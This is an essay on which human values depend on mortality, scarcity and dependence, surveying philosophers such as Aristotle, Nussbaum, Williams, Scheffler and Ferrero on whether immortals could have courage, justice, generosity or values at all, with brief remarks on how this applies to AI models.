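# Which human values depend on vulnerability, and which would survive without it

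## The question and the distinctions it needs

People are mortal, run short of things, and need one another, and they learn their values under these conditions. Many of those values help them cope. Thrift guards against shortage, loyalty brings help, and courage gets people through danger. Philosophers have long asked what would happen to such values in a being that lived under different conditions, such as a god, an immortal, or a human greatly altered by technology. The question now applies to AI as well. Language models learn about values from the writings of vulnerable people, but a model does not age or go hungry, and its developers can copy it. Some of what it learns may therefore make sense only for creatures that face danger.

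Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, imagined promising a dying friend on a desert island that the friend's fortune would go to a jockey club. After his rescue, he sees that a hospital would do more good with the money. The friend can no longer reward him, reproach him or refuse him a favour, and because nobody else knows about the promise, breaking it would not weaken other people's faith in promises. Smart, who judged each act by its consequences, concluded that he ought to give the money to the hospital, but admitted to being "pretty sure that in practice I myself would keep the promise".

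Smart thought that the balance of reasons favoured breaking the promise, but he admitted that he would keep it anyway and put this down to habit. Here the admission matters as much as the verdict. Promises are useful largely because people can help and hurt each other, so one can ask whether promising could exist at all among agents who could do neither, whether such agents would have any reason to keep a promise, and whether an agent who had already learned to keep promises would go on doing so regardless. Smart's verdict and admission answer the last two questions for his own case, but that case is mild. Neither the dead man nor gossip can harm him, but he is still mortal and will still want other people's trust.

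### Three exposures

*Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) reports that vulnerability is commonly defined in bioethics as a raised risk of harm, a reduced capacity to protect oneself, or both. That definition is too broad for sorting values, because different harms give rise to different values. Vulnerability here means being open to death or injury (mortality, for short), to shortage (scarcity), or to harm from losing the help of others (dependence).

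A being can have one of these exposures without the others. A billionaire faces almost no ordinary shortages, but she will still die, and she needs doctors to treat her and courts to protect her claim to her money. A hermit on good land relies on hardly anyone, but a failed harvest or a broken leg could kill him. The gods of Olympus cannot die, but in Homer a human wounds two of them in battle, so even a being that cannot die may be open to injury. A software agent with copies on several machines can survive the destruction of any one machine, but it still needs electricity and the permission of whoever owns the machines. Copying also makes it unclear whether the agent dies when one running copy ends or only when all of them do.

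In a passage from *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), quoted in the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin says that talk of vulnerability always implies a threat and someone who could carry it out or prevent it. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view from the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who writes of "layers" of vulnerability that circumstances add and remove. The paper is about people who confide in chatbots, but its analysis does not depend on that setting. Someone may be hard to sway with bad arguments but very vulnerable to loneliness, and a bereavement can change what she is vulnerable to.

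### Means, ends and origins

An instrumental value is something an agent values as a means to something else, while a final value is something it values for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. Perhaps it is good because their needs are met, and perhaps that is good because it gives them pleasure. If we keep asking why, we sooner or later reach something that "just is" good, whose value does not derive from anything else.

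A thing has final value when it is valuable for its own sake, but that value can still depend on the world around it, and so change when the world does. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing the contrast between ends and means with the contrast between goodness a thing has in itself and goodness it gets from elsewhere. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), set out the resulting claim that some final values depend on more than a thing's internal properties. A family might treasure a grandmother's ring for its own sake because she carried it through a war, and an identical ring from a shop would not replace it. The ring's final value would then depend partly on the danger she faced.

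How a value began also doesn't settle how someone holds it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes two stages in David Hume's account of promises. People first keep their word out of interest, because they see that everyone gains when promises can be trusted. "Afterwards a sentiment of morals concurs with interest", Hume writes, and becomes a further obligation. A value's rationale is the need or danger that made it useful to those who learned it, which is a historical fact. Whether the value is now instrumental or final depends on how its holder treats it, and it is a separate question whether the holder has good reason to treat it that way.

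Experiments give some support to the idea that people feel bound by a promise even when breaking it would not harm them. *Promises on the go* reports field studies with 406 students at a German cafeteria. In one study, 63% kept a promise to pay back at least two of four euros, although they could foresee no harm, to their reputation or otherwise, from breaking it. Among students who faced the same choice without having promised, 22% paid money back.

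The students may have just disliked disappointing someone who was counting on them. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tested that explanation with a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides what another receives. As Ismayilov describes the design, some recipients had high hopes because a different dictator had made them a promise. Those hopes did not make the new dictator any more cooperative. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their own word for its own sake, though Ismayilov notes that researchers disagree about this. The people in these studies had formed their habits in a world where breaking a promise usually has bad consequences. The results show that the value of keeping promises can guide a choice when those consequences are briefly absent. It is much less clear whether it would still guide an agent for whom they were permanently absent.

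### Three kinds of dependence

A value can depend on vulnerability in three ways, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

A value's dependence on vulnerability is constitutive if the value could not exist, or would make no sense, without vulnerability. For example, devotion to nursing the sick could not exist if nobody could fall ill or come to harm. A close parallel is the view of promising that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls ontological conventionalism, on which a promise exists only within a social practice of promising, much as a home run exists only within baseball.

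The claim that a value depends on a vulnerability can be tested by trying to describe, coherently, an agent that has the value without the vulnerability. One good description refutes the claim, whereas surveys cannot test it. The difficulty is deciding whether the agent's value is still the same one. Immortals who mended one another's machines might show something like a nurse's concern, but people could reasonably disagree about whether this was nursing. Martha Nussbaum's arguments about whether immortals could be brave involve the same kind of question. An agent could even face this difficulty in its own thinking, when its goal uses terms that its new model of the world no longer contains. Researchers call this an ontological crisis.

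Final values can also depend constitutively on vulnerability. In *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability*, Liedo and Rueda (2021) observe that many people find raising children and caring for the sick valuable in themselves, and that some form of vulnerability prompts each of these activities. They conclude that our descendants should preserve certain vulnerabilities. The observation doesn't establish this conclusion, because one can value a nurse's devotion and still prefer a world where nobody needs nursing. Liedo and Rueda also call severe illness a misfortune that hardly anyone wants.

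Justificatory dependence means that the reasons for holding a value no longer apply once vulnerability is gone. Promise-keeping, as Thomas Hobbes understood it, is a clear example. He held that the bonds of a promise get their strength "from Feare of some evill consequence upon the rupture", so on his view the reason to keep a promise disappears when the fear does.

On other accounts of promising in the encyclopedia, much less would be lost without vulnerability. T. M. Scanlon holds that someone who breaks a promise wrongs a person he has led to count on him. Seana Shiffrin links the power to promise to having close relationships on terms of equal respect. An agent whom nobody could punish would have no Hobbesian reason to keep its word, but it could still mislead people, and it might still want friends. The case of the dead friend on the island is a problem for some of these theories, because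 a dead man has no expectations to disappoint.

The test for whether a value depends on vulnerability is to list the reasons anyone can offer for it, remove those that require vulnerability, and see what remains. Formal theory helps where the reasons concern advantage. A game-theoretic model can show, for instance, whether cooperation still benefits a party that the other side cannot hurt. It cannot show whether advantage was the only reason to cooperate, and losing one reason proves little about whether a value depends on vulnerability if other reasons still hold.

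Causal dependence concerns the facts about how a value arose or what sustains it. A woman who went hungry as a child may be unable to bring herself to throw away bread. If hunger produced her thrift but no longer sustains it, the thrift should continue even when she has plenty of food. If the fear of going hungry again sustains it, years of security should weaken it. The first outcome is called persistence, which means that a value continues to guide choices after its rationale has gone.

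Researchers can separate values that depend on vulnerability from those that would survive without it only by observing what happens when vulnerability changes. They can compare people before and after they come into money, trace societies through the end of a hardship, or build simulated agents with and without a need. Random changes help a great deal, because people who work their way out of poverty may have been unusual to begin with, whereas a lottery draws its winners at random from among the tickets.

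These kinds of evidence cannot replace one another. Smart thought his promise had lost its justification, but he still expected to keep it. The opposite can also happen. A man who comes into money has at least as much reason as before to help his neighbour, but he may stop helping. That would not show that his reason had lapsed, and we could not have predicted his conduct from a proof that it had.

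### Invulnerable to what?

All of this assumes that an agent could be free of vulnerability, but there is reason to doubt that any agent could be entirely free of it. In *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, Coeckelbergh (2011) examined the hopes of transhumanism, the movement that wants technology to lift human limits such as ageing and disease. He asked only whether people could become invulnerable, leaving aside whether they should want to. He concluded that enhancement transforms vulnerabilities rather than abolishing them.

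Coeckelbergh points out that protective technologies bring dangers of their own, as when antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. Xu and colleagues call vulnerability "pathogenic" when attempts to protect people create or worsen it. A mind that moved into a computer would still need some sort of body, perhaps a virtual one, and the information that made it up would depend on material that can break down. Any being that can reflect on its dangers suffers from knowing about them, and any being that lives among others can be affected by what they say and do. Coeckelbergh's example is Michel Houellebecq's novel *The Possibility of an Island*, where cloned hermits live in fenced compounds and feel less sadness than we do, but also less desire and joy.

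Coeckelbergh's last argument is that valuing anything makes us vulnerable, because caring about a person or a landscape leaves us open to its loss. The Stoics tried to escape this by ceasing to care about external things, but he doubts that any being that values things and engages with the world could fully do so. Complete invulnerability would require absolute isolation, and he calls a being that achieved it "a particularly strange kind of god".

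Coeckelbergh's claim that at least one new disease escapes our control for every disease we learn to prevent or cure is an extrapolation from medical history. Even if it is right, the new diseases might be milder than the old. In a later book on the subject, Coeckelbergh at times hints that our attempts to protect ourselves might leave us more vulnerable overall. Blackford (2013) objects in *Book review* that nobody has a neutral scale for weighing every kind of harm against every other, so it makes no more sense to say that the total has risen than to say that it has fallen. The same objection applies when Liedo and Rueda call posthumans, the radically enhanced successors whom transhumanists imagine, less vulnerable than humans "all things considered". It does not apply to their narrower claims that vulnerability comes in degrees, and that an uploaded mind could be much safer from bodily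 decay while an outside threat could still destroy it.

The argument from valuing doesn't depend on a forecast, and it bears most directly on which values would survive. If Coeckelbergh is right, an agent with nothing to lose would value nothing outside itself, which would settle the question for that agent. But an agent could be free from mortality, scarcity and dependence and still lose something it cares about. It might, for example, mind very much if somebody felled a forest it loved. Such an agent could still have values, so the question of which ones would survive remains open for it.

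We therefore have to say what a being is invulnerable to. A lottery winner is invulnerable, at most, to ordinary shortage. A software agent with good backups is safe from the loss of one machine, but not from an owner who deletes every copy. An argument about beings that cannot die doesn't apply to either without further work, since the winner is mortal and the agent can lose all its copies at once.

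## Whether beings that cannot die could have courage, justice and generosity

The Greeks told stories about gods who were much like people except that they could not die, and Greek philosophers used them as a test case. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asked which virtues a god could exercise. He could find no acts of justice for gods, because he thought they would look absurd making contracts and returning deposits. Nor could he picture them facing danger because it is noble to do so. On generosity, he asked "to whom will they give?" and added that it would be strange for gods to have money at all. He thought it would be tasteless to praise them for temperance, since they have no bad appetites. He concluded that the only activity left for a god was contemplation.

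Aristotle's gods are immortal, but they also face no shortage, depend on nobody and have no unruly desires, so his remarks leave open which of these conditions rules out which virtue.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum focused mainly on mortality. Her chapter "Mortal Immortals", in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), is about Lucretius, the Roman poet who argued that fearing death is irrational. In one of his arguments, he compared a life to a banquet, which has a natural end (Fischer, 1999, *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*). Nussbaum developed this into an argument that removing mortality would bring about "the death of value as we know it", although people who wish to live forever imagine having friendship, love and justice without end. Samuel Scheffler has since argued that valuing in general depends on limited time. Nussbaum's argument is easier to check because she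 considered each virtue separately.

In *And All Shall Be Changed*, Bierson asks what use the virtues would be to Christians after the resurrection. He separates two claims that Nussbaum's argument can support. The first is that immortals could not have the virtues, which would make the virtues' dependence on mortality constitutive. The second is that immortals would have no reason to care about having them, which would make the dependence justificatory. He thinks the first claim is too strong but the second is a serious threat.

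### Courage

Nussbaum writes that courage consists in "a certain way of acting and reacting in the face of ...". The gods do not face death, so they cannot have the courage of Achilles. Their attitude to pain is at most a "pale simulacrum" of that courage.

Nussbaum's argument depends largely on her definition of courage. Fischer answers that people can show courage in the face of horrible pain, disfigurement, separation from those they love, or financial ruin, and an immortal could face any of these. Ordinary usage supports him. A prisoner who stays silent under torture, knowing that his captors need him alive, is brave by any normal standard. Greek myth has an immortal example in Prometheus, who stole fire for humankind. Zeus punished him by sending an eagle to eat his liver every day, and it grew back every night, so his immortality made the punishment worse. Nussbaum set a wider condition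 in an earlier book, *The Fragility of Goodness*, where she wrote that courage requires "the risk of death or of serious damage" (the passage appears in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*).

Bierson replies that even a god whom nothing can harm could be brave, because having a virtue is different from exercising it. A woman who spends her life in safety is still brave if she would do the right thing in danger, much as a glass packed in wool is still fragile. Likewise, a god is brave if it would have risked its life had it been mortal. Aristotle would probably have called such courage incomplete, since he held that perfect virtue involves both the will and the deed.

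But Bierson doubts that this reply helps the gods much. Calling a god a coward would mean that it would act badly if it were a radically different kind of being, which it never will be. Bierson says he would not be moved if someone criticised him for being unable to hunt with a spear, and he thinks the gods could dismiss the charge of cowardice in the same way.

The comparison with spear-hunting seems too quick, because what someone would give up for a friend is part of how much he cares about the friend now. A man who would drop his friend at the first sign of trouble is a worse friend even in a year without trouble, and the friend would have reason to mind. A god's friends might also mind if he would drop them if he were mortal. But the man could face trouble tomorrow, whereas the god could never be mortal. So much about Apollo would have to change before he could die that there may be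 no fact about what he would do as a mortal.

Bierson also considers the lesser dangers that would remain, such as losing one's reputation or position. He thinks that anyone who defends courage by pointing to these dangers concedes that it has lost much of its importance. A retired veteran still needs some courage, but less than he did on active service, and every further safeguard in paradise would reduce that need. This is a good argument about a being that is safe in every way, but it doesn't show that death is what matters, because an immortal who could suffer for a thousand years has more to fear than most veterans.

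### Justice and promises

Nussbaum argues that political justice is so serious because it deals with resources, such as food, that people need to live. If nobody needed these resources, she says, their distribution would not matter in the same way, and justice would become "optional or pointless". She agrees with Aristotle that debates about contracts among gods are ridiculous. Bierson explains her point by comparing cheating in a game, which is bad, with the oppression of the global poor, which is far worse.

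Fischer replies that even if nobody could die of deprivation, a just distribution might still determine whether some people had a minimally decent standard of living. Immortals who felt hunger but could not starve would have good reason to argue about food, and if the others cheated one of them of her share, she might go hungry for centuries. Nussbaum's argument therefore works only for immortals who are also free of scarcity, and it works because they are free of scarcity rather than because they cannot die.

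Beings with plenty could still treat one another unjustly over rank. Bierson imagines a racist in paradise who has everything he needs but still feels insulted, because he wants higher standing than his equals of another race. A community of such people could humiliate some of its members without depriving them of resources.

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that justice was the virtue that most obviously continued after death, because people would still be subject to God. Bierson reconciles this with Nussbaum's view using Aquinas's own distinction between distributive justice, which governs people's dealings as members of a community with a common good, and commutative justice, which governs dealings between private persons. Letting someone die of poverty is a distributive injustice, breaking a promise is a commutative one, and letting a worker die of poverty by refusing to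 pay him is both. Bierson counts obedience to God as commutative, whereas Nussbaum was writing about political justice, so Aquinas's argument does not refute hers.

Mortality does affect part of commutative justice, including promising, which is Bierson's example. Promises matter more to mortals, because they can die if they trust the wrong person. A promise is also one of the few ways to influence what happens after one's death. The philosopher Philippa Foot gave the example of parents who rely on someone's promise to secure their children's future if they die. Smart's promise to his friend on the island was of this kind, and immortals would never need to ask for one. But they would still lend each other tools and confide secrets, and would want to be able to trust each other's word, so they would still have reasons to keep promises.

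### Generosity, moderation and friendship

Aristotle saw two obstacles to generosity among the gods. None of them needs anything, and they have no money to give. Bierson adds that a giver can also have too much. In Luke's gospel, a poor widow's small offering is more generous than the gifts of the rich. Half a million dollars is half of a millionaire's fortune, but only 0.05% of a billionaire's. As a fortune grows without limit, any fixed gift becomes a share of it that shrinks towards zero. Bierson concludes that an infinitely rich person could never be financially generous, because no gift would be a sacrifice.

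This treats sacrifice as essential to generosity, which is open to dispute. A giver who loses nothing can still take trouble to find out what someone needs, and give it without wanting thanks. Later in his paper, Bierson says that people with the virtue of liberality, which concerns the right attitude to possessions, are pleased when others have what they need, whoever provided it. An infinitely rich giver could have that attitude. If generosity does require sacrifice, infinite wealth would rule it out, but an immortal with a limited income could still give away more than was comfortable.

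Some forms of giving require a recipient in difficulty. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, expected compassion to disappear in heaven, where he thought there would be "no miseries to be pitied, no wants to be relieved". Immortals who lacked nothing could still give each other presents, as comfortable friends do now, but they could not relieve anyone's distress.

Nussbaum describes moderation as the management of appetite in a being whom excess can make ill and eventually kill. Bierson adds that people need it most where there are temptations, which is why people advise against shopping for food when hungry. An immortal who could not fall ill would have no health reason to be moderate. If nothing tempted it either, it would also lack the reason Bierson gives.

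But Bierson also argues that moderate people enjoy things more. At the same dinner, an appreciative guest takes some pleasure in the mediocre dishes and great pleasure in the exquisite ones, while a grumbler finds even the exquisite ones only passable. If indulgence makes appetite grow, an immortal glutton will need more and more for the same satisfaction and will eventually run out of new pleasures. Living forever would then be a reason to be more moderate. This argument depends on a psychological claim that Bierson bases on Aquinas and Augustine, without experimental evidence. It would not apply to a being whose appetites did not grow with indulgence.

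According to the blog post *Nussbaum: Immortal Mortals* (2009), Nussbaum also implies that a friendship lacks a certain depth if one friend cannot sacrifice herself for the other. The blogger answers that a woman's love is no less valuable if she is willing to die for her friend but never has occasion to, and that she can also give up parts of her life, such as her time. The first answer works for a mortal, but an immortal could never have occasion to die for her friend, and so faces the same difficulty as the god who would have been brave.

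Nussbaum also argues that immortal children would not need parents to survive, and immortal citizens would not need a city, so their relationships would take on the "optional, playful character" of the gods' relationships in Homer. Fischer has a good reply, which is that parents protect their children from psychological as well as physical harm, and that a failed marriage would hurt immortals too, perhaps for much longer. He grants that they would also have forever to reconcile or find someone else. Relationships would stay serious among beings who could make each other miserable, so in this case dependence matters more than mortality.

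### Virtues for a world without danger

Bierson's own proposed solution is that the virtues are the dispositions people need to enjoy ideal conditions. Bierson observes that philosophers usually look for the value of virtue in virtuous acts, which are most useful when things are going badly. But virtues also affect what people enjoy, and this matters most when things are going well. A generous person is glad when a friend wins promotion, while an envious one may grow bitter. In a world where everything is as it should be, a vicious person will want it to be different. He will always be dissatisfied if he cannot change it, and if he can, he will cut himself off from the good that everyone else shares.

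Bierson makes this argument about the "new creation", the perfected world that Christians expect after the resurrection, and parts of it depend on that setting. Being just guarantees contentment there because everyone has what they ought to have, but among Homer's gods, an envious god strong enough to take what he wanted might enjoy himself very much. Bierson thinks it likely that, on a secular view, vice sometimes serves a person best. He also relies on religion in his main argument for courage, which is that people will need it to enjoy the presence of a God who is good but fearsome.

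He also relies on Christian premises when he refuses to accept that virtue would become useless in a world without disease or danger, as medicine and firefighting would. One premise is that God allows suffering partly to build character. Bierson compares God to a coach who puts her athletes through gruelling practice. She can justify it if it prepares them for competitions, but not if it only makes them better at gruelling practice. Someone who doesn't believe that suffering has a purpose can accept that some virtues would lose their value.

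Other parts of the proposal, including the arguments about growing appetites and baseless fears, do not depend on religion. Some people are afraid on aeroplanes even though they know that flying is safe, and a child who is afraid of the dark cannot enjoy looking at the stars. Similarly, an immortal who still felt fear would need something like courage to enjoy its safety. Bierson also expects a perfect world to contain activities as well as pleasures. Its inhabitants would need practical wisdom to take part in them, just as a baseball player still needs his skills after making the team.

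These reasons all concern the virtuous agent's own enjoyment rather than other people's needs, because nobody in Bierson's paradise is in need. But an immortal might not live in paradise.

### An immortal among mortals

When Aristotle asked whom the gods would give to, he assumed that they had only each other for company. He said that even a man devoted to contemplation chooses to act virtuously insofar as he is human and lives with other people. An immortal could live with other people too. Homer's gods constantly meddle in human affairs, and some have human children.

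Distributive justice regains its full importance when immortals live among mortals. If an immortal who never eats owns the only granary in a famine, whether she opens it matters just as much as it would if she were hungry herself, and she has less excuse for keeping it shut. Nussbaum traced the urgency of justice to the fact that "we all really need" what it distributes, but justice is urgent here even though only the people outside the granary need the grain. David Hume denied that we owe justice to creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, but his objection is about unequal strength and would apply to a mortal tyrant as well.

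If an immortal lived among mortals, promises to the dying would matter again. The parents in Foot's example could hardly find a better guardian than one certain to outlive their child. The immortal would also have people to treat with compassion and generosity, though its gifts would involve sacrifice only if its means were limited.

Loving mortals would give an immortal only some scope for courage, because a danger to them is not a danger to the immortal. But the immortal is certain to lose them, and Fischer's list of things people can face with courage includes separation from loved ones. In the *Iliad*, the sea goddess Thetis knows that her son Achilles will soon die at Troy, and she brings him new armour anyway. Prometheus went further and accepted terrible pain for creatures whose needs he did not share.

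An immortal living among mortals would still have little need for moderation. A greedy immortal might eat food that mortals needed, but the fault would then be injustice. An immortal and a mortal could be friends, but the friendship would be lopsided, because an afternoon together would use up some of the mortal's limited time, while the immortal would always have more. Still, the mortal's lifespan would limit what they could do together, so the immortal could not put off seeing the mortal forever.

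### Nussbaum's change of mind

Nussbaum later turned against her own argument. Her essay "The Damage of Death", in the 2013 collection *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, criticised the views of "a younger Martha", according to Soifer's (2017) review of the book. In a talk for the lecture series *Chicago's Best Ideas*, Nussbaum used the same phrase for her 1994 self and said that her attempt to reconcile people to short lives had been flawed.

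Her change of mind about death is clearer than any change about virtue. She had always thought that Epicurus, the Greek philosopher whom Lucretius followed, was wrong to argue that death is nothing to us. She now locates the flaw in his argument somewhat differently, and gives Fischer part of the credit. In a passage that appears in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discussion of the collection, she writes that most deaths are bad for people "because they interrupt their cherished projects". She also rejects Bernard Williams's claim that immortality would inevitably become tedious.

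Nussbaum still has doubts about immortality, but they are largely about who would get it and what it would do to everyone else. An immortal might live on while the people around her aged, or the rich might live forever by making use of the poor. If everyone lived forever, the world might not be able to support them, and relations between generations could suffer. Soifer does not report that Nussbaum withdrew any claim about courage, justice or generosity, and Nussbaum could consistently keep them all. Courage might require death even if death is a terrible harm, just as some kinds of heroism require war. But she has clearly given up using such claims to console people for being mortal.

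### What each virtue depends on

The virtues differ in both their constitutive and their justificatory dependence on vulnerability.

| Virtue | Could it exist without vulnerability? | Would there still be reasons for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Courage | Yes, without mortality. A being with nothing to lose could have the disposition at most. | Fewer as dangers shrink. If none remained, the clearest would be the need to master groundless fears. |
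| Distributive justice | Yes, where people have claims to goods or standing. | Yes, in full, while anyone is in need. Among beings that need nothing, mainly fairness about rank. |
| Keeping promises | Yes. | Yes, though less would hang on some promises if nobody could die. |
| Generosity | Yes, if the giver's means are limited. If they are infinite, only if generosity needs no sacrifice. | Yes, while others can benefit. Compassion needs someone in distress. |
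| Moderation | Yes, in a being whose appetites can get out of hand. | Health would no longer be a reason. Enjoyment would be, if indulgence makes appetites grow. |
| Friendship | Yes, but without any real prospect of dying for a friend. | Yes, though the ties would be less serious if friends could not hurt or lose each other. |

Philosophical argument can do much less to establish causal dependence. Bierson does mention the possibility that people may become brave only by doing brave things. If so, a god who had never been in danger could not have become brave, but someone who became immortal after a dangerous life might stay brave. The same could be true of generosity, if people learn it by giving things up. Two immortals might then be equally safe and have the same reasons for acting, but differ in their virtues because one of them used to be mortal.

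## Whether anything matters to an agent with unlimited time and no needs

Nussbaum went through the virtues one by one, asking what immortals would lose. More broadly, Bernard Williams thought an immortal would eventually run out of reasons to go on living, and Samuel Scheffler doubts that it could value things at all. Both were considering unlimited time, but an agent might also have no needs, so that nothing it did would be useful to itself or anyone else.

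### Running out of reasons to live

Williams took the title of "The Makropulos Case" (1973) from a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept the play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, alive for 342 years. Nothing interests her any more, and she finally refuses the elixir and dies. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would lose interest in life as she did.

Williams's argument depends on a distinction between conditional and categorical desires. Someone with a bad tooth wants it treated if she is going to stay alive, but she does not stay alive in order to have it treated, so her desire is conditional. A categorical desire, such as the desire to finish a novel, gives her a reason to stay alive. Williams held that a person with a settled character finds only a limited range of things worth doing, so with enough time she will have done them all and become bored. She might escape boredom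 by changing her character, but then it is unclear why she should now want that future for herself.

Fischer replies that some pleasures keep their appeal if we space them out. Big Questions Online's *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (2014) adds that pessimists treat projects like the books in a library, which an immortal would eventually finish, and forget that people keep writing new ones. Thomas Nagel could not imagine becoming bored with life, and wondered whether Williams was more easily bored than he was. Nobody has lived for centuries, so confidence on either side may reflect temperament more than evidence.

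Even if Williams was right, his argument does not show that value depends on death. It applies to any life long enough to use up a person's interests, including one that ends after ten thousand years. Things matter to that person until her interests run out.

### Scheffler's argument

Samuel Scheffler went further in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He had some sympathy with Williams, but his argument does not depend on boredom. Its steps are roughly as follows.

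1. A human life has stages, and what counts as success depends on the stage. Learning to read is an achievement for a child but not for most adults.
2. Concepts such as health, danger, loss and safety get much of their content from our knowledge that we could die at any moment and will certainly die in the end.
3. People have to decide what is worth caring about because they do not have time for everything.
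4. A life that could not end would have no such stages, no danger of death and no overall limit on its time.
5. Someone living that life would therefore lack much of what makes valuing possible for us, and it is unclear whether values would guide her at all.

He concluded that "an eternal life would, in a sense, be no life at all". This is mainly a claim of constitutive dependence, and it applies to every value.

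Scheffler's argument applies to a narrower range of beings than it may seem to. In a 2015 post for the think tank IEET, John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of endless life. In the first, people do not age, but an accident or a murderer can still kill them. In the second, nothing can kill them, but they can choose to die. In the third, they cannot die at all. Scheffler's argument is about the third kind, and he says in a footnote that he assumes people either die or live forever with no risk of death. Most advocates of longer life hope for one of the other two. Danaher accepts much of the argument and thinks some of it also applies to those lives, because a person who faced fewer threats would presumably think differently about safety and health.

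Scheffler's own account of valuing also makes the conclusion harder to reach. In lectures published as *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) says that someone who values a thing believes it is valuable, is open to various emotions about it, thinks those emotions are merited, and sees reasons to act on its behalf. A man who values a friendship is glad when it goes well, is hurt when it goes badly, and sees a reason to visit his friend. These responses make sense only if the friendship can go well or badly, but they don't require the man to be mortal. Scheffler therefore needs premises 1 to 3 to show that nothing could be at stake for an immortal in the way friendships are at stake for us.

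### Ferrero's reply

In *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, Luca Ferrero (2015) agrees with Scheffler that deliberation and valuing require some kind of limit, but thinks Scheffler has chosen the wrong one.

Ferrero accepts that growing up and growing old shape many human concerns, but sees no reason why we could not want a life that stayed at the mature stage. Some philosophers think a life needs an ending as a story does, but Ferrero doubts that a life has to form a single story. A story can also resolve without stopping, as a passage of music can resolve and lead straight into the next one.

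Ferrero describes an endless life as a series of overlapping stretches. At any time, a person tries to make her plans and commitments fit together over the part of her past and future that she can identify with. She cares about the more distant future only in a general way, because she cannot tell what she will want by then. The stretch she identifies with shifts as she moves through time. This already happens in ordinary lives, since most middle-aged people have dropped some of the ambitions they had at fifteen.

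Ferrero objects to the second premise much as Fischer objected to Nussbaum. Immortals could still suffer pain, disappointment and betrayal, and they could comfort one another. Big Questions Online adds that loneliness hurts today even for someone who has forever to find company.

In *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, Oskam and Buben (2026) argue that such losses might be even worse for an immortal, because death would never end her regrets. But grief often fades within a human lifetime, and they give no evidence that an immortal's grief would last.

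Ferrero's main argument concerns the third premise. He says that an agent faces "structural scarcity" when choosing one option means permanently giving up another that nothing else can fully replace. The number and quality of the options make no difference. Even someone with a thousand splendid options faces structural scarcity if taking one permanently rules out another that the rest can't fully replace.

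The opposite condition, structural abundance, requires that all the options be interchangeable or become available again later, that mistakes and delays do no lasting harm, and that the agent have enough time and ability to go through all the options in any order.

Suppose an immortal woman has a brother and a closest friend who are also immortal. Her brother's only opera opens in Vienna on the same evening that her friend marries in Lima. She can hear the opera at a later performance and visit the couple whenever she likes, but the opening night and the wedding will each happen only once. Neither can replace the other, and her unlimited future does not let her attend both, because they fall on the same evening.

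She therefore has to ask whether her brother needs her more that night than her friend does, which is a question about what matters. She can make the wrong choice, and even if she makes the right one, she can regret what she missed. The choice also affects later ones. If she goes to Lima, she may meet people there who become part of her life for the next century, and her brother may stop inviting her to things.

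Suppose the opening night and the wedding recurred every year, exactly as before, and nobody minded which she attended first. She would only have to decide on an order. The philosopher Richard Wollheim thought that all of an immortal's decisions would be like this, and that weather reports would become immensely important. Ferrero can accept this about a world of abundance, but he would say the same of a mortal there who had time to do everything on offer before she died. So death is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of scarcity that matters.

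Infinite time alone does not guarantee abundance, though several philosophers have assumed that endless time would bring it sooner or later. Ferrero quotes Jorge Luis Borges, whose immortals know that "in an infinite period of time, all things happen to all men". But someone who counts upwards in even numbers can go on forever without reaching an odd one. An endless history might likewise keep branching, so that some possibilities never come round again. Ferrero conjectures only that a life in such a history is conceivable, not that our universe is like this. That is enough to answer the objection that the idea of a recognisable immortal life is incoherent.

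Scheffler concedes in another footnote that immortality would not remove every form of temporal scarcity, so he and Ferrero disagree about whether the scarcity that remained would be enough. The example of the opera and the wedding may overstate that scarcity, because the woman must miss one particular wedding but can still go to others. A mortal who trains as a surgeon may never have time to become a violinist as well, while an immortal could spend a few centuries on each. Many of the largest choices in human life are between kinds of life, and for an immortal these could become choices about which to live first.

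Ferrero can reply that some kinds of life would disappear while an immortal was busy with others. Oskam and Buben make this point about competitive hot-dog eating, which nobody can take up once the contests have ended. This seems right, but then how much she would have to give up depends on how quickly her world changed. In a very stable world, she might never have to decide on a purpose for her life, though she would still have to decide where to be on a given evening.

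### Long lives with short memories

In *Value in Very Long Lives* (2017), Preston Greene describes an immortal who is much more like us. She remembers the recent past well but barely remembers the distant past. She has fifty years left on her contract as a philosophy professor and does not know what she will do afterwards. She also does not know whether she will ever die.

Greene answers Williams, who imagined immortals with perfect memories, by arguing that their memories would fade. Living longer does not improve memory, and remembering an infinite past would presumably require an infinitely large brain. People tire of repetition only when they remember the earlier occasions, so a completely forgotten meal can seem new. If an immortal's experiences vary enough that she forgets each one before it recurs, even an infinite life might never feel repetitive. Greene adds that boredom might be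 treatable, as depression often is, without turning the patient into someone else.

But the immortal also knows that she will one day forget the people she now loves. Greene replies that each period of her life would still overlap with the next, because in each century she would remember enough of the previous one to connect the two. On many theories of personal identity, she would therefore be the same person throughout, but the overlap would not preserve her attachments. She would always have things to care about, but in ten thousand years they might be entirely different.

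Greene answers Scheffler by pointing out that people generally prefer good things to come sooner, and that an immortal could share this preference. If she gave no weight to anything more than a thousand years away, she would make decisions today much as a mortal with a thousand years left would. But the mortal's deadline gets closer while the immortal's stays a thousand years away, so the immortal would always have some reason to hurry, but never a more pressing one.

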